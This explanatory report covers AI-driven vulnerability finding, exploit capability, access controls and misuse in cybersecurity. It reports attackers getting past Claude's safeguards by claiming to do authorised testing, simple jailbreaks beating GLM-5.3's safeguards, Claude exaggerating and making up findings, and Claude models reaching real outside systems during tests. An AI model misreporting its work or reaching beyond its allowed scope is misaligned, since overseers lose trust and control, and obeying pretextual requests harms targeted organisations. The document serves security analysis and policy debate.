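*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of curl that someone with access to Mythos Preview ran for Stenberg in May. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the curl security team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false positives. Stenberg concluded that the hype about the model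 was "primarily marketing", since he saw no sign that it beat the AI tools he had already used. He also wrote that AI tools in general are far better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers.

Scanning curl was a hard test for Mythos Preview because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. The model still missed some vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* describes a later release that fixed 18 vulnerabilities after a community effort that followed the Mythos scan, including one that had been in the code for 25 years. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, reports that the security company Aisle accounts for 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person. Aisle's engineers used AI tools on curl for about a year, and Stenberg credits the skilled people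 behind the tools as well as the tools themselves. The result suggests that how people use a model matters about as much as which model they use, although a year of expert attention is not comparable with one scan.

In late October, curl joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service, and on 5 November it received 45 vulnerability reports at once. Anthropic's system had rated 44 of them low-severity and one medium. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

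| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all low-severity | 5 (11%) |
| Ordinary bug | 36 (80%) |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report was wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. The confirmation rate was low partly because the curl project had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

Of the scanner's 45 curl reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, and 11% identified what curl considers a vulnerability. The 91% is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. VulnCheck used an early, incomplete set of the curl verdicts to question the dashboard figure. But that figure covers findings that outside firms had reviewed, and no such firm had reviewed the curl reports.

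Most of the work for curl is deciding what a report means. In the talk slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. This fits the benchmark results, in which models could patch most of the flaws they were shown. Some of the scanner's suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Two weeks after the reports arrived, eleven of the bugs were still open. Stenberg wrote that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

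By then the team was receiving reports from many other people using AI, about ten a day during one week in October. In response, since 26 October it has required anyone reporting a low- or medium-severity flaw in curl to do so publicly. Only reports of more serious flaws remain private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) describes the change as a matter of survival for overloaded maintainers and hopes that outsiders will help with the work. Attackers can now read about these flaws before a patch exists. Coordinated disclosure is meant to prevent that, but the team no longer has enough people to do it for low- and medium-severity flaws.

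### Ways around the repair bottleneck

The fastest repairs Anthropic reported came from companies working on their own code, which don't have to contact an outside maintainer or wait for a volunteer. In the first three weeks of Claude Security's public beta, users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic. A customer selects some of its code, and Claude traces how data moves through it. For each suspected flaw, Claude explains how to reproduce it, states how confident it is and drafts instructions for a patch, which a person must approve. Anthropic does not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were, so the total is not directly comparable with the 629 patches in open-source projects. Still, the large difference in speed suggests that how repairs are organised matters as much as their technical difficulty.

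Volunteer projects cannot simply copy this arrangement. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security will support patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack (The Next Web, 2026). The money comes as credits for using Claude, so it pays for computing but not for maintainers' hours.

OSS Scanner removes the wait for outside review. Before the launch, professional testers assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version, in 48 projects. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. This looks far better than curl's 11%, but the trial excluded lower-severity findings, the only kind curl received, and the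 testers were not the projects' own maintainers. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption software is very widely used, said that Anthropic's reports, including unreviewed ones, were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people".

The service makes some allowance for overworked maintainers. They can tell Anthropic which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, much as Apache's committees did, and they can pause the reports. Unreviewed findings carry no 90-day deadline. But Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

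Defenders can also make flaws matter less without finding them. If a clinic never uses its booking system's file-upload feature, switching the feature off protects the clinic from every flaw in that code, including those nobody has discovered. Security engineers call this reducing the attack surface, meaning the code an attacker can reach. *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* (Rohlf, 2026) argues that repairing flaws one at a time "scales poorly", because engineers learn nothing about the remaining flaws by fixing one.

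Anthropic tried the idea on 25 open-source projects with more than five million lines of code. *Anthropic set Claude on 25 open-source projects and it found 493 flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude listed over 17,000 settings, of which 3,842 affected a security control, and flagged 493 issues. Claude found 162 risky combinations of settings that the software accepted without a warning, and 94 of these silently switched off a protection. In one case, unnoticed for 21 years, an administrator who required every visitor to present a certificate could cancel that requirement by choosing another option meant only to delay the check.

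Such changes can protect users until developers can fix a long backlog of individual flaws, but the flaws stay in the code and remain dangerous to anyone who needs the feature. The 493 issues are also only findings, and someone who knows each project still has to decide which features its users can do without.

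## Does strengthening defenders also strengthen attackers? Defensive accelerationism and dual use

Anthropic's plan resembles defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, a broader proposal for dealing with dangerous technology by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Anthropic's 2025 post does not use the term. The goal of both is for defence to advance faster than attack. But Buterin also wants to prevent any small group from ending up in control, and Anthropic decides for itself who gets its strongest models.

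### What Buterin proposed

Buterin introduced d/acc in his late 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) reported that he was responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted faster technological progress with few restraints. Buterin also objected to the opposing camp, which feared AI and wanted to put it under trusted control. Unchained quotes him complaining that both sides had too many plans for giving a few people "extreme and opaque power" and hoping they would use it wisely.

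In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) restates the idea as two tests for a technology. It should help people defend themselves more than it helps them cause harm, and it should spread power instead of concentrating it in an elite that decides for everyone what is right. He prefers the defence of democratic Switzerland to that of medieval lords in their castles. His examples of progress include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and Community Notes, which lets X users add context to misleading posts.

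A model that finds vulnerabilities is harder to fit into d/acc than clean air or a vaccine, which are of little use to an attacker. The model favours defence only if somebody controls who uses it and for what. The more strictly Anthropic controls this, the more it becomes the kind of central authority Buterin distrusts. Giving the model to everyone would spread power, as he wants, but would also equip attackers. Work such as switching off unneeded software features comes closer to both favouring defence and spreading power, since it protects users without giving attackers anything.

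Buterin did not expect defensive technology to be enough against the most dangerous AI. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025), he also proposed both making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm and imposing a worldwide "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90–99%. Anthropic's cyber programme includes neither measure. Anthropic assumes that models will keep getting better at attack and tries to give defenders these capabilities before attackers have them.

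### Differential access

*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee et al., 2025), published a few months before Anthropic's post, explains how a developer could give defenders an advantage by shaping who can use advanced cyber capabilities, which it calls differential access. It describes three approaches, which become stricter as the capabilities become more dangerous.

A developer should promote access to low-risk capabilities, for example by releasing the model openly or paying for defenders to use it. It should manage access to riskier capabilities by checking who its users are and giving the most trusted users more freedom. It should deny access by default to capabilities that could, for example, give a poorly funded criminal group the abilities of a nation-state, but still provide them to a few selected defenders.

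Ee and colleagues suggest judging a model's risk by rating its skill in several areas of cyber work, from 0 for no skill to 6 for the skill of a well-resourced state. The model should then be treated according to its highest rating. They also warn against restricting access too strictly. Adversaries can steal a model, build their own or use an open one, and defenders who have been denied similar tools would then face an "offensive overhang", in which attackers have capabilities that defenders have had no chance to prepare for.

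Anthropic has moved between all three approaches. It offered Sonnet 4.5 to everyone, came close to denying access by default with Claude Mythos Preview, and has managed access in tiers since October 2026.

### The line between finding and exploiting

Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 to find flaws and avoided advanced exploitation, an approach that relied on the two skills being different. For a while, they were. In early 2026, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the Firefox vulnerabilities the model had found, and it succeeded in only two cases after several hundred runs that cost about $4,000.

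Mythos Preview, announced in April, could turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding the model. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reported that a newer, unreleased research model had built five attack chains, sequences of steps that together achieve what no single step could. The chains targeted Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, and needed little or no action by the victim. Anthropic did the work in a research setting, and TECH+ (2026), a Japanese technology site, reported no confirmed use in real attacks.

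So Anthropic's choice of which skills to train in 2025 did not limit what later models could do. Anthropic had partly predicted this when it argued that cyber skills appear anyway as models improve. It has since written that the improvements that make a model better at patching vulnerabilities also make it better at exploiting them.

Anthropic answers the objection with a historical comparison to fuzzing tools, which also help attackers but ended up favouring defenders. The comparison partly holds, because developers can test their code before releasing it, when attackers have nothing to attack yet. But a fuzzer only finds a crash, and turning that crash into an attack used to take rare skill. Fuzzers therefore didn't remove the shortage of skilled attackers, which had been protecting a lot of badly maintained software. Anthropic reports that people without security expertise could get Mythos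 Preview to build the attack as well as find the flaw.

### Criminals and spies have used Claude

In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threaten to publish it. In November it disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, as SC Media notes, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The attackers told Claude they were doing authorised security testing. This is an awkward case of dual use because an honest tester could have made the same request.

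Security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other companies check whether the same group had attacked them. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else did. Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, said the attackers had not invented anything new. Anthropic reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, so the attackers had to check its results.

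The critics mostly disputed how independently Claude had worked and how new the attack was. Their objections weaken the case for an "inflection point" in 2025 but do little to show that the misuse was harmless. Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which sold the tool and investigated its misuse.

The company's next large report covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic (2026) found that AI had carried out or coordinated the attack in most of these operations, whereas earlier users might have asked a chatbot for advice. The attackers ranged from state services to individuals working alone. Anthropic reported no misuse of Mythos Preview's successors except one case of distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). This is an encouraging sign for the newer safeguards, though Anthropic can count only the misuse it notices.

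Some of the danger has come from testing rather than from customers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models reached real outside systems during tests, and OpenAI has disclosed similar incidents. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies.

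### Organisations that patch late

Much of the harm in cybersecurity comes from vulnerabilities that are public but that only some users have patched, as Anthropic noted when introducing a study of such flaws in June 2026. A patch for the clinic's booking system protects every clinic that installs it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. A model can help attackers write an exploit sooner, but it doesn't get the patch installed sooner at a clinic whose only technician comes once a month.

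*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, April 2026) predicted that attackers would therefore exploit known, unpatched flaws more often. The problem is worse for equipment that owners rarely update. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a warning that cheap AI attack tools will hit security cameras, door controls and industrial systems harder than ordinary office networks. Finding more flaws can therefore make people who patch late less safe for a time, even when everyone discloses flaws responsibly.

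Leaving the flaws alone would not protect these organisations for long, because attackers are getting capable models of their own. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run without supervision, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation got a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which put the cyber abilities of a Chinese open-weight model released in June level with those of Opus 4.6, released in February.

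Its successor, GLM-5.3, came out in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. In the researchers' simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's Chinese developer, Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

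Withholding Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders roughly five months. That was not enough for open-source projects, since most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers by May still had no known fix in November. Of all the objections to Anthropic's approach, the best supported is that repairs did not keep up.

Anthropic has tried to use suppliers to reach organizations that are slow to patch. In August, it said it was building Claude Mythos 5 into security products that defenders already use. Ee and colleagues recommend the same approach for schools, water utilities and hospitals, which attract attackers but cannot afford much protection. This approach should work well where a supplier can update its customers' systems for them. A hospital with old equipment that nobody can safely switch off still needs other protection.

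### How Anthropic controls access

Anthropic's 2025 post described one way to tell honest users from dishonest ones. A single request to look for a flaw in a login page is ambiguous, so Anthropic also summarised activity across an organisation's account. Thousands of automated requests aimed at unrelated companies, for example, suggest an attack. This monitoring works only on models that run under the developer's supervision. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that open-weight models are the greater danger because criminals can run them privately.

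With Mythos Preview, Anthropic restricted access as well as monitoring use. The restriction on the technology itself lasted two months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that in late May the company said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would release models of similar ability within weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. An Anthropic manager told Reuters, in an interview carried by teiss, that if a student asked Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in some code, for example, it would refuse and the older, weaker Opus 4.8 would answer instead.

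Red Hot Cyber reported that Anthropic suddenly suspended Glasswing partners' access to both models on 12 June and said it was working with the US government. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for critical American organisations. By October, newer versions were available, and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described the public versions as blocking "most cyber work".

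Security professionals who need more can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Since 6 October it has had three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the change as an expansion for vetted professionals. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) are as follows:

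| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 |

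Applicants for every tier have to prove their identity and describe their work. Organisations seeking Red Team Access also need background checks and evidence such as professional certifications. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

In the example that Ee and colleagues gave, the most important and best-protected defenders, such as the makers of operating systems, would get the most freedom. Anthropic instead assigns tiers mainly by the work someone does, so running a power grid is not enough to qualify for the top tier. This keeps dangerous abilities away from people who have no use for them, even at trusted companies.

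OpenAI gave more people access sooner than Anthropic did. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had directly trained to identify vulnerabilities, according to Fortune (2026). At the same time it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which individuals and companies could join by verifying their identity. In June, while Anthropic was still choosing organisations for Mythos, OpenAI made its specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber model more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI's approach reaches more small defenders, but it also creates more accounts that an attacker could steal or obtain by lying. Anthropic moved closer to this approach in October, when it made individuals eligible for Mythos models through Defense Access.

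### Who gets left out

Glasswing's first partners included some of the richest companies in the world. Red Hot Cyber put the intended limit at around 200 organisations, which left out nearly all defenders. Until May, Anthropic also restricted what partners could pass on. It then let them share information about threats with others who might have similar vulnerabilities, as Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported.

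Z.ai used this complaint to promote GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. But Z.ai also restricted access at first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company let vetted partners test the model for two weeks before publishing the weights for anyone to use. Publishing them spreads power, as Buterin wants, but the model's weak safeguards do little to favour defence.

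There is a good argument for starting with large suppliers, because a fix in Windows or Chrome protects even users who have never heard of Glasswing. This approach does less for small projects and businesses whose software no large partner maintains. Defense Access partly fills this gap. Individual researchers and volunteer maintainers can apply with a paid account, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Smaller testing firms can also qualify for Red Team Access, but they must submit more paperwork, and reviews have been taking longer than the two-week target.

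Safeguards also obstruct legitimate work. SC Media reports that Anthropic admitted when it introduced them that blocking would "create friction" for research and some defence, and the company warns that even approved users may have permitted work blocked. Participants normally have to let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes this as specialists accepting closer surveillance in exchange for fewer filters. That is a difficult condition for a bank or hospital whose code and records are confidential. Kovacs's *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (2026) reports that by early September Anthropic had announced a system combining automated monitoring with zero data retention. The system was not yet generally available when the three tiers opened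 in October.

Even with wider eligibility, power remains concentrated in Anthropic, which sets the rules and can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks them. The suspension in June shows that defenders who depend on one company can lose access suddenly. Buterin would presumably prefer that users or the public had some say in the rules.

### The commercial interest in the warning

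Anthropic sells both the models whose dangers it describes and protection against those dangers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets AI companies keep making money from their most dangerous models while helping to decide which defenders get an advantage. Even withholding Mythos Preview was good publicity, because it meant announcing that the model was too powerful to sell.

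Some facts don't fit a purely commercial explanation. Anthropic gave up general sales of the model for two months, and according to teiss it charged the same for Fable 5 as for Mythos 5, so customers paid no extra for the version with fewer safeguards. The free credits it gives defenders are weaker evidence, since they also help turn defenders into regular customers. AISI's finding that Mythos Preview could carry out a complete attack on a simulated network is a better reason to take the warning seriously, because AISI does not sell models.

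The model may not have been as exceptional as Anthropic implied. APNIC (2026), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, published an article by a researcher who had reproduced such discoveries with commercially available models. The researcher credits the software that organises the models' work more than the models themselves. Repeating a published discovery is easier than making it first, and the researcher had built the software. But Aisle, the company that found so many flaws in curl, has also claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests. If the researcher and Aisle are right, Anthropic exaggerated its model's importance, and keeping it from the public gave less protection than Anthropic suggested. The wider danger would then be greater, since attackers would not have needed to wait for a model like Mythos.
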